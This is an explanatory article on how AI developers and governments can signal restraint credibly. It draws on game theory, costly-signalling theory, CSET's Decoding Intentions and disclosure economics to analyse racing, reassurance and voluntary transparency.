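# Credible signalling and transparency between AI developers and governments

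## Why AI developers and governments mistrust one another

Credible signalling in artificial intelligence (AI) is the problem of showing a rival or a regulator that one's promises of restraint are sincere. Restraint means developing AI more slowly or carefully than one could, and racing means developing it as fast as one can. A few companies build the most capable AI systems. Governments regulate those companies, and some governments, above all those of the United States and China, also compete with each other over the technology. A company or a state may sincerely prefer that everybody hold back, but one that planned to race in secret would claim the same preference, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart.

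A signal is an action or message by which one party tries to change what another believes about its intentions or conduct. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses a broader definition that includes anything observable that others can use to judge a developer, from a list of ethics principles to what a company conspicuously leaves unsaid. Transparency means making information about your systems, plans or conduct available to others. Verification is a check by someone other than the party concerned that a claim is true or that the party has kept a rule. A company that publishes its own safety tests is being transparent, but the tests aren't verified until an outsider examines them.

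### What each side wants to know

A government wants to know how dangerous a developer's systems are and whether the developer takes the precautions it advertises. But the developer profits from giving reassuring answers and may not know the true ones. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that neural networks are hard to interpret, so people who understand a system's technical details can still fail to predict how it will go wrong. The developer, in turn, worries that a regulator that cannot assess risk will write rules that are far too strict or far too lax, and a careful company cannot be sure that candour will lead to sensible treatment.

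AI developers want to know whether their competitors are still spending on safety or quietly cutting back on it to release models sooner. Governments want to know whether their rivals have an undeclared AI project, or will start one as soon as it looks worthwhile. Asking directly is nearly useless in both cases, because a party that intends to race has the most to gain from having its denial believed.

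Political scientists studied this kind of mistrust long before AI. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when some settlement would leave both better off, and found essentially two mechanisms. States have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to keeping a bargain that both sides currently favor. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both mechanisms to states competing for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and puts more weight on the failure to commit.

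The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. Good information can reduce uncertainty about what a rival intends. The temptation to cheat is harder to address, because if a rival will benefit from cheating next year, even perfect knowledge of its intentions this year helps little, since those intentions can change.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the distinction precise. Suppose two sides each choose either to restrain or to race, with the payoffs below. The letters are standard notation, and higher numbers are better for the side in the first column.

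| Payoff | This side | The other side | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (reward) | restrains | restrains | 3 | 3 |
| T (temptation) | races | restrains | 2 | 4 |
| P (punishment) | races | races | 1 | 1 |
| S (sucker's payoff) | restrains | races | 0 | 0 |

In an assurance game, which game theorists also call a stag hunt and some writers on AI a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other, but races if it doubts the other's restraint. How much doubt is too much? Let p be the probability that one side gives to the other's restraint. Restraint then has an expected payoff of pR + (1−p)S, and racing has pT + (1−p)P. Restraint pays when

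p(R−T) ≥ (1−p)(P−S).

The left-hand side is the loss from racing against a partner who would have held back, and the right-hand side is the loss from holding back against a racer, each weighted by its probability. Solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the other side's restraint at which one's own restraint pays:

p* = (P−S) / ((R−T) + (P−S)) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2.

A side should show restraint if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same, but this threshold, p*, depends on the payoffs. If showing restraint against a racer becomes worse, so that S falls from 0 to −2, p* rises to 3/4. If exploiting the other side's restraint becomes nearly as attractive as mutual restraint, with T at 2.9, p* rises to about 0.91, and a side will show restraint only if it is almost sure its rival will.

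If T is raised above R, to 4, restraint has an expected payoff of 3p, while racing has 4p + (1−p), or 3p + 1. Racing is better by 1 whatever p is, so even a side certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

Better information can therefore solve an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, usually by detecting and punishing cheating. Suppose a side that races against a restrained rival has a 50% chance of being caught by that rival, and incurs a penalty of 3 if caught. The expected value of T then falls from 4 to 2.5, below R, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game with a trust threshold of 2/3. The two sides still need to trust each other, but enough trust now makes restraint the better choice.

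### What a bare promise can do

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make, and later go back on, without penalty. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such statements can sometimes be informative, contrary to the common view. In its example, a worker tells an employer whether her ability is high or low. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job simply pays better, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

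A promise of restraint resembles the claim of the worker who wants the better pay, because whoever makes it benefits from being believed, whether or not it is true. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about a variant of the assurance game. In the table above, even a side that plans to race gets 2 if the other restrains and only 1 if it doesn't, so either side will promise restraint whatever it plans to do.

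Aumann's logic did not predict people's behaviour very well. In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) ran the games with 162 participants in Barcelona, mostly undergraduates, who earned about $10 each. One player in each pair first sent a written statement of intent, and then both chose. In assurance games, players who received a promise to cooperate cooperated themselves 94% of the time, while without messages only 35% of all choices were cooperative. Messages had this effect even though the trust thresholds were quite high, from 2/3 to 7/8. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages had almost no effect. Senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, but 90% of all choices were defections.

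The order of the choice and the message also mattered. When everyone knew that the sender had fixed her choice before writing the message, the cooperative move followed a promise only 52% of the time, which Charness could not distinguish statistically from play without messages. The conditions favoured communication, since the players were anonymous students with small sums at stake and no history of deceiving each other. The success of messages in the assurance game may therefore not carry over to rival states, though their failure in the prisoner's dilemma probably does.

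### Which game is AI development?

Askell and colleagues, all three of whom gave OpenAI as their affiliation, leave the answer open. They study companies, and count a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and the social effects of its systems. From the same inequality as the one above they read off five conditions that favour cooperation:

- High Trust: a greater p.
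- Shared Upside: a higher value of mutual cooperation, R.
- Low Exposure: a smaller loss from cooperating alone, which means a higher S.
- Low Advantage: a smaller gain from exploiting others, T.
- Shared Downside: a worse result when everyone defects, P.

High Trust raises a side's belief that the other will cooperate, and the other four factors lower the threshold that belief must reach for cooperating to be the better choice. In the assurance game in the table, raising R from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3. Cutting P from 1 to 1/2 while R stays at 3 has the same effect.

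Transparency can raise p, the probability that others assign to a company's cooperation. If a company gives others evidence of its intentions and actions, they may become more willing to cooperate, which gives the company more reason to trust them. Askell and colleagues warn that distrust can build in the same way. They expect close competition between the leaders to worsen the problem, because cutting corners is more valuable when the lead is small. They also note that any change in payoffs or beliefs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Someone unsure which game is being played therefore has a reason to prepare for the prisoner's dilemma.

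Askell and colleagues compare the body through which American nuclear operators inspect one another with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme of self-regulation. The nuclear body has a better reputation, and they suggest this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions. The main weakness of their analysis, as they acknowledge, is that it treats cooperation as all or nothing and assumes that each company correctly understands what the other is doing. Real companies can disagree in good faith about whether one of them has broken an agreement.

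*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries competing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will get AGI, and it receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with a probability x below one half. If at least one accelerates, each country's payoff falls by c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or conflict between great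 powers.

Accelerating therefore yields an expected gain of g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the rival is already accelerating, both countries incur c either way, so accelerating is always the best response. If the rival is restrained, a country incurs c only if it accelerates. When g is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the payoffs are ordered as in an assurance game.

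If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, then g = 2. A shared cost (c) of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma. A shared cost of 3 gives R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, with a trust threshold of 2/3. With these payoffs, the threshold always equals g/c, so it falls as the shared cost grows relative to the prize. It reaches 1 when c = g, the point where the prisoner's dilemma begins and each side would have to be certain that the other will cooperate.

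Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated game in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the careful pace brings greater benefits in the meantime, because a breakdown then puts more future benefits at risk. Retaliation deters cheating only if a country can detect it, so Abraham and colleagues want mechanisms for sharing information and verifying commitments. Even with these mechanisms, a country that cheats and reaches AGI first escapes retaliation because the game has ended.

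Abraham and colleagues leave much of the mistrust out of their model by assuming that both countries know all the payoffs and risks and judge them alike. They list this assumption among the model's limitations.

Other analysts get different games by assigning different values to danger and restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, get an assurance game by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because they judge that cooperation and deterrence both limit the risks. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, vary the harm from losing control of superintelligence and the gap between the two states. They also find an assurance game for some values. For others, both states race, both pause without needing to trust each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard continues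 because it sees a chance to overtake.

Not every race sets developers' private interests against the common interest. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a short race in which cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster. The two interests conflict only if the corner-cutter's risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers tend to choose safety on their own, and below 33%, the group is better off if they cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players do better in each round than two safe ones. Over the whole race, mutual safety is worth 59, and mutual unsafe play is worth 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so unsafe play is worse for both players once the risk exceeds about 13%.

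These results depend on quantities that nobody has measured, most importantly the size of the catastrophe. Governments will act on their own beliefs about these quantities, which may differ. If one government thinks the danger outweighs the prize and its rival thinks the reverse, the first would reciprocate restraint and the second would exploit it. The cautious government therefore has to find out what its rival believes about the risks as well as what its rival is building.

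Four views dominate the debate over how developers and governments can earn each other's trust. Advocates of costly signals hold that a party shows its sincerity by accepting a loss that a dishonest party would not find worthwhile. Others favour voluntary disclosure and public pledges, which developers and governments can begin without waiting for a law or treaty. Advocates of verification argue that outsiders must check the parties' claims, because progress can stay hidden and a party may still be tempted to cheat after making a promise. Sceptics about transparency doubt that the parties should rely so heavily on disclosure, since it can mislead, and news of a rival's progress can speed up the race.

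## The case for costly signals

An honest developer and a dishonest one can make the same promise, so advocates of costly signals look for actions that only the honest one would take. If a company takes a step that would make no sense for a company planning to cut corners, outsiders have good reason to believe it, even without a treaty, an inspector or any liking for the company. They only need to see the step and have a fair idea of how much a developer with worse intentions would have lost by taking it.

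A costly signal is credible when a dishonest sender would not find it worth the cost. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that the signal must be costly for a hypothetical sender whose aims differ from the ones it professes, but need not cost an honest sender anything.

### Education as a signal

The idea comes from labour economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can pick out productive workers when they cannot observe productivity before hiring. Employers can observe education, which workers choose and which takes money, time and effort. Spence argued that education can reveal ability only if it takes less of these for able workers than for others. If it took the same for everyone, all workers would weigh the same wages against the same burden and make the same choice.

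In his example, low-productivity workers produce 1 and pay y for y units of education. High-productivity workers produce 2 and pay only y/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1, and sets wages accordingly. A low-productivity worker then skips education if

1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1,

and a high-productivity worker gets it if

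2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore produces a separating equilibrium, in which honest and dishonest senders act differently and the receiver can tell them apart. If the requirement is below 1, everybody studies, and if it is above 2, nobody does. In both cases the employer learns nothing because the two groups act alike, an outcome economists call pooling.

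Spence also found that separating workers by education can be wasteful. Education adds nothing to productivity in his model, so raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each high-productivity worker another 0.4 and gives the employer no further information. Signalling can even leave everybody worse off. Without it, the employer pays all workers their average product, which is 1.8 if a fifth of them are in the low-productivity group. With it, low-productivity workers get 1 and high-productivity workers keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education. Likewise, an industry in which most developers are honest could spend more on proving its honesty than the proof is worth.

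AI differs from Spence's job market in two ways, one that makes signalling harder and one that makes it easier. First, Spence's employer keeps hiring, learns what each worker was worth and corrects its beliefs, so a wrong belief about education does not last. A government judging a rival's restraint gets very few such lessons, and it may discover a mistake only after the rival has pulled ahead. Second, Spence's workers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, so their signals have to be costly to be credible. The few companies that build the most capable AI systems deal with the same governments year after year, and a company that wants to be believed next year has some reason to tell the truth now.

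### When the dishonest side has more to gain

For an AI developer, separation requires two things:

- The honest developer's cost of signalling is no more than its gain from being trusted.
- The dishonest developer's cost is no less than its gain.

In Spence's example, both groups gain the same amount from being taken for productive workers, a wage of 2 instead of 1. A developer that wants trust in order to abuse it may gain more from being trusted than an honest one. Suppose the honest developer is in the assurance game described earlier and the opportunist is in the prisoner's dilemma. Being trusted then raises the honest developer's payoff from 1 to 3, a gain of 2, and the opportunist's from 1 to 4, a gain of 3.

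If the signal costs both of them the same amount, no price separates them in the right direction:

| Price to each developer | Honest developer | Opportunist | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pays | pays | both |
| 2.5 | refuses | pays | only the opportunist |
| 3.5 | refuses | refuses | neither |

Suppose an honest developer would pay up to 2 to be trusted, and an opportunist up to 3. If a signal costs both of them the same amount, somewhere between 2 and 3, only the opportunist will pay, and a government that treats payment as proof of honesty will trust the wrong company. A large donation to safety research is therefore poor evidence of good intentions if an opportunist could afford it just as easily. The signal has to cost the honest developer at most 2 and the opportunist at least 3.

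Opening internal records could meet that test, because it costs a company more if it has something to hide. Suppose any developer that lets outsiders read its safety records bears a cost of 1, in staff time and exposed trade secrets. An opportunist that has been cutting corners loses a further 4 if the readers notice, through fines and departing customers. If they notice with probability q, the opportunist's expected cost is 1 + 4q, which reaches 3 when q is 1/2. If q is only 1/4, the expected cost is 2, and the opportunist will open its records too.

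Opening a company's records works as a signal of honesty only if the readers are fairly good at finding what a dishonest company would want to conceal. The signal also fails if an honest developer's trade secrets are worth more than 2, because that developer will refuse to open its records and will look guilty. Open records spare outsiders from judging a company's character, but competent people still have to review them.

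Outsiders can also learn from conduct that nobody intended as a message. Spence notes that a worker who gets an education need not think of it as signalling. Rosenstock similarly separates the "natural" signals that AI organisations give off in ordinary business from "artificial" ones such as agreeing to an audit. Natural signals are useful to people who lack the power to extract commitments from a developer, or who cannot evaluate the complicated technical work that a commitment covers. They may also be more reliable, at least until the organisation realises that outsiders are watching them. For example, a company that knows its rivals count its safety researchers can hire some for show.

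### Four ways to pay

Political scientists took up Spence's idea to explain how states make threats believable. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Tying hands means making a promise that the sender will be penalized for breaking. For example, a leader who publicly vows to defend an ally faces a domestic penalty, called an audience cost, if she backs down. A sunk cost is one the sender incurs when signalling and cannot recover whatever it does next. Fearon's example is the expense of mobilizing troops.

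In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. Fearon was puzzled that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

Tying hands can secure restraint from an AI developer even when outsiders cannot tell whether it is honest. In the developer example, an honest developer keeps its word, so it never incurs the penalty. An opportunist gets 4 by breaking a promise of restraint and 3 by keeping it, so, as with the penalty for cheating described earlier, it will keep its word once the expected penalty exceeds 1. Both then make the same promise and behave the same way afterwards, so outsiders get the restraint they wanted without learning which kind of company they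 are dealing with. This restraint lasts only as long as the penalty does. If the law behind the penalty lapses or the public loses interest, outsiders face an opportunist that they still cannot identify.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, showed that Fearon had described only two of four mechanisms. The sender can incur the cost when it signals or later, and the cost may or may not depend on whether the sender does what it said.

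*Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies all four mechanisms to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote the report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The table pairs each mechanism with an example from the report.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | later | yes | a public commitment to test and evaluate models |
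| Sunk costs | now | no | large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | later | no | tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | now | yes | investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender will incur in the future, all at once or over time. Quek's main example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding the weapons and paying specialists are installment costs. The later costs can be just as large. Quek puts the specialised infrastructure for holding nuclear weapons in local airbases at $384 million in total, and estimates that maintaining a single base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year. Accounting for chips is similar, since somebody has to keep the records accurate every year.

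The drawback of installment costs is that the sender can often stop paying them. If a government announces that it will monitor its data centres for ten years, observers have to guess whether it will still be doing so in year six. Quek observes that this creates a commitment problem, and that the sender may need to tie its hands to solve it. A government could do so by writing the monitoring into a law that is hard to repeal.

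Reducible costs are costs that the sender incurs up front but can offset by doing what it said it would do. Someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more believable with her bags already packed, because she has done part of the work of leaving. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation made his threat to fight more believable because fewer Americans would be in danger if war broke out, though it did little to help win a war.

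This mechanism is attractive for promises of restraint because it can make a signal cost an opportunist more than an honest developer, as separation requires. Suppose research on interpretable models costs any developer 3, and a developer that goes on to work carefully recovers 2 because it needed the research anyway. The net cost is 1 for the honest developer and 3 for an opportunist that never uses the results, which satisfies both conditions. But if the research also helps the opportunist debug and sell its products, and it recovers even 0.5, its net cost falls to 2.5, less than its gain of 3, and it will invest too.

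### Costly signals as AI policy

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will incur a political, reputational or monetary cost if it backs down or fails to make good on a promise or threat. Strictly, this describes only tied hands, because sunk and installment costs fall on the sender whether or not it keeps its word. The difference matters for some of CSET's own proposals. For instance, CSET lists licensing and registration requirements for algorithms among the sunk costs, but if careful and careless developers pay the same fee, the fee doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Registration could still be informative if a careless developer found the required disclosures harder to make.

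The report's three case studies cover military AI and autonomous weapons, the American government's promotion of "democratic AI" (AI designed and used with commitments to human rights, civil liberties and privacy), and companies that release large language models. In the third, CSET discusses Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The report classes what Anthropic gave up by waiting as an installment cost and treats the delay as a sign that the company wanted to avoid frantic corner-cutting. Yet a company whose product wasn't ready would also have waited, and would have given up nothing. To read the delay as restraint, an outsider would have to know that Anthropic could have released Claude earlier and would have profited from it.

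The case study on democratic AI shows how a signal can cost its sender more than intended. By tying its AI policy to human rights, the United States strongly signals its values, but it risks charges of hypocrisy and a breach with partners that do not share those values. CSET acknowledges other limits. Companies lead much of the innovation, and their interests may conflict with those of their home governments. They may also weigh costs differently from officials or from firms in other countries. Officials can misread a signal if they lack the background to judge the technology, and openness meant as a signal can conflict with privacy and security.

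CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* advises leaders to fit signals into a broader strategy, and to consider how and through which channel to reveal a capability as well as whether to reveal it. A commitment is more credible when a government and its companies send compatible messages. The paper also recommends using costly signals in table-top exercises with allies and competitors, so that each side learns how the other interprets them before a crisis. These exercises are probably its most useful suggestion, because the hardest thing to estimate in costly signalling is what a step would have cost an insincere rival. That cost depends on plans the rival keeps private, and American and Chinese officials are likely to misjudge each other's costs.

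### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Most of the theory of costly signals between states concerns threats, in which a state tries to show that it will fight. A government that wants others to believe in its restraint has to show instead that it means no harm, which political scientists call reassurance.

Proving resolve and offering reassurance differ in who gains most from being believed. When two states dispute a territory, the one that values it more also gains more if its rival gives way. It may therefore accept a sacrifice that would deter a state that cares less, even if the sacrifice is the same for both. In reassurance, the party with bad intentions may gain more from being believed. In the developer example, the opportunist gains 3 from trust and the honest developer only 2. Burning money can therefore prove resolve, but it can't prove good intentions when the opportunist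 has more to gain.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd applied the idea to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's strategies at the end of the Cold War.

The payoffs in the earlier table show how the same risk can cost the two types different amounts. Suppose that a government restrains first on one part of its AI programme, before it knows what its rival will do. Let k be the stakes in this first step, measured against the stakes in everything that follows. If the rival restrains too, an honest government is better off by k than if it had raced, because it prefers mutual restraint. An opportunist is worse off by k, because it has passed up a chance to exploit its rival. If the rival races, either type loses k. With p as the probability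 that the rival restrains, the first step has an expected cost of

k for the opportunist, and

(1−p)k − pk = k(1−2p) for the honest government.

The opportunist would gain 3 from being trusted later, so it will fake the first step unless k is at least 3. When k is 3, the honest government loses 3(1−2p), which is no more than its gain of 2 if p is at least 1/6. Taking a risk can therefore separate the types where a loss that is the same for both could not.

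The conditions are demanding, though. With these payoffs, the first step must put three times as much at stake as everything after it, and there must already be a little trust. If p is below 1/6, no first step works, because a larger one only leaves the honest government worse off. Other payoffs would change these thresholds, but the difficulty would remain, because the small gestures an honest government can make most easily are also the ones an opportunist will copy.

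Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory, and their results strongly supported the direction of its predicted effects. But in a later article, Yoder argues that models of reassurance have made it look easier than it is, and describes three obstacles to reassurance that mostly don't affect signals of resolve.

The first comes from shifts in power. A rising state that is still weak has good reason to cooperate whatever its aims, because open hostility would provoke stronger states to hold it back. A hostile rising state therefore does best to cooperate until it is strong and then pursue its real aims. In terms of the developer example, the opportunist gives up nothing by sending the signal, since cooperating is already its best move. Yoder uses this to explain why Americans found China's intentions so hard to read in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn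 the international order, but cooperation also spared it from containment and protected its economic rise, so a hostile China would have behaved the same way. American uncertainty led to competitive hedging rather than war.

Rising power has the opposite effect on threats. A state willing to fight over an issue while weak will be even more willing when strong, so its present threats are a good guide to its later conduct.

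A state that is behind in AI but catching up has the same reasons to misrepresent its aims. If it persuades the leader to relax its chip export controls by talking about joint restraint, it benefits whether or not it means to restrain itself after catching up. An honest laggard cannot easily prove that it is sincere, because others can't test its intentions until it has the power to act on them.

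The second obstacle is that reassurance tends to be too costly for honest states. A state that cuts its forces or forgoes an efficient offensive weapon becomes more vulnerable to third parties and to the state it is trying to reassure. An arms control agreement is informative only if it favours the other side, since a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself. By contrast, a state that buys weapons to back up a threat can use them if war comes, which offsets part of the signal's cost. In Quek's terms, threats often involve reducible costs, while military restraint involves sunk ones. A government that slowed its AI programme would likewise give up capability that it might need against a country outside the arrangement.

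Yoder finds few pure examples of tied hands in reassurance, although they ought to be the remedy because an honest sender loses nothing by them. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but they are less likely to punish one who withdraws a concession to a rival, especially if the voters are hawkish. Experiments have found that broken assurances carry weaker audience costs than broken threats, or none. Allies might punish a broken assurance, but only if the leader needs them, they could find another partner, and they dislike the change in policy. If the assurance was to a shared rival, they may well welcome its end. Reassurance also has to hold for years and across changes of leadership, and Fearon doubted that leaders could tie their hands that far into the future.

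The last obstacle is that outsiders may not know which issue a state's behaviour is about. A state can cooperate on what matters little to its rival and still be hostile on what matters most. When it acts uncooperatively, it will want the rival to believe the cause was a minor, local concern. Yoder cites Nazi Germany, which explained its aggression in the 1930s as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans. But such an explanation may also be true. The United States quarrelled with Britain in the Western Hemisphere during the 19th century, and once those disputes were settled in its favour, the two turned out to agree on most of the broader issues Britain cared about. A state making threats has less reason to hide its priorities, because it wants concessions on what it values most.

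The motives behind decisions about AI are easy to misread. A government that keeps a powerful model from the public may be worried about accidents or may want the model for its armed forces. A company that stops publishing its methods may fear misuse or may want to keep them from competitors.

Yoder leaves room for reassurance. A stronger state could impose limited containment on a rising one regardless of its behavior, so that a hostile state could no longer avoid all opposition by pretending to be friendly. Or it could withdraw from a region and see what the rising state does with its new freedom. Both methods can make later cooperation more informative, but the first harms a friendly state as well as a hostile one, and the second exposes the stronger state to the danger it is trying to assess. In AI, giving a rival more freedom in order to learn its intentions would be especially risky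 if a lost lead were hard to recover.

### How people read costly signals

Everything so far assumes that receivers work out what a signal would have cost a dishonest sender and draw the right conclusion. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested this with signalling games played for real incentives, once over the internet and once in a laboratory with a sample from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost along with their threat, as the theory predicts, but receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid.

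The cost in these games was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. But Quek had set the payoffs so that the only equilibrium was a separating one, so a receiver who reasoned as the theory assumes would have taken payment as proof of resolve. Threats that cost nothing deterred 51% of online recipients and 56% of those in the laboratory. Receivers gave cheap talk more weight than the theory allows and gave the costly signal no extra weight.

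Quek followed this with four survey experiments, one for each mechanism, on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon's online labour market in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one mechanism, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. In the sunk-cost version, X had paid the cost and could not recover it, while in the reducible-cost version it would get the full amount back by carrying out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to do so, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

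| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the mechanisms, a low cost did not raise credibility. Average credibility fell slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance. Participants knew that X could have paid up to 10, so they may have taken a payment of 2 as a sign of half-heartedness, as Fearon had suspected they would. A high cost raised credibility clearly for sunk costs and modestly for tied hands. For installment costs, the difference between high cost and no cost was not statistically significant, perhaps because people discount future costs. Credibility rose with each increase in cost only for reducible costs.

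This seems to be good news for developers that invest early in the means of keeping their promises. But comparisons between the mechanisms need care, because the scores for the four signals already differ at a cost of zero. A free signal scored 4.45 when worded as tied hands and only 3.11 when worded as reducible costs. That gap of 1.34 is larger than the 0.85 gained by raising a sunk cost from 0 to 10. The wording evidently influenced people a good deal, and reducible costs had more room to rise because they started lowest.

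The participants were also ordinary Americans judging imaginary countries, with nothing at stake. Quek cites a study in which a highly elite sample responded to costly signals much as the general public did, so the results may be informative about officials too. The larger limitation is that all of these experiments were about threats, while a promise to develop AI more slowly is a reassurance.

*Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley 2024), a working paper, reports an experiment on whether recipients place more trust in promises that take the sender more effort to make, when the content is the same. Recipients trusted the higher-effort promises more often, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients did not say that they believed these promises more. The effort influenced what recipients did without giving them any real information,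 so a developer that puts visible effort into a pledge might win trust that it has not earned.

Governments may find it hard to convince a foreign public that they are showing restraint. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022) reports a survey experiment in which a representative sample of the American public reacted to another state's hostile and friendly moves. Mobilizing a small part of an army convinced people of hostile intent, but they remained sceptical of conciliatory gestures, even the withdrawal of a large part of the army. Of these moves, withdrawing troops is the closest to holding back an AI programme. If the public reacts to AI in the same way, a government could give up a great deal to show its restraint and still not be believed, while a single report of a secret project would convince people that it was racing.

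## The case for voluntary disclosure and pledges

A developer with a good safety record may not need an expensive gesture if it can show people the record. Advocates of voluntary disclosure hold that developers can earn trust without a law or treaty compelling them. They can publish information that outsiders can check, and they can pledge to work safely and accept an agreed penalty if they don't. Once the most careful developers do this, the others come under pressure to follow, because customers and governments will wonder why they haven't.

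### Why silence counts as bad news

The theory behind that pressure comes from two economists who published in the same year. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He can say as much or as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because anyone can open the box later and count. If he says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they should assume that there are exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that fits his statement, so he does best to tell the whole truth.

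Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same for a salesman who can withhold data about his product but can't misreport it. Milgrom also had regulated firms and their regulators in mind. Economists call the result unravelling. Suppose, for example, that developers' safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, that each developer knows its own, and that the public's trust in a developer matches the quality it expects. If nobody publishes anything, the public expects 5 from everyone, so every developer above 5 gains by publishing. The remaining silent developers average 2.5, so those between 2.5 and 5 publish too. The silent group's average then falls to 1.25, and the process continues until only the very worst have no reason to publish.

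Unravelling avoids two weaknesses of costly signals. Nobody has to waste money, as workers do in Spence's model, and an opportunist with a bad record cannot gain trust by outspending an honest developer. But a record covers only past conduct, so an opportunist that has behaved well so far can still publish a good one.

Grossman asked whether governments that already punish lying also need to compel disclosure, and found that under his assumptions they don't. But *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that unravelling, the process that leads sellers to disclose voluntarily, requires antifraud statutes strong enough to keep them truthful.

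### Where the argument breaks down

Grossman considered only disclosures that cost almost nothing to make or check. Suppose instead that publishing costs a developer c. Let t be the quality at which a developer doesn't mind whether it publishes or not. Those below t stay silent and average t/2, so

t − c = t/2, which means t = 2c.

If c is 2, every developer with a quality below 4 stays silent, and the public expects a quality of 2 from all of them. A developer at 3.9 is nearly twice as good as the public thinks, but proving it would leave it with 1.9, less than the 2 it gets by staying silent. If c is 5 or more, nobody publishes.

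Paperwork may be the smallest burden that disclosure places on an AI company. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that a company documenting its systems' limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where it is weak. A risk the company has documented but not fixed can hurt it more than one it never acknowledged, and a competitor that says little avoids this problem.

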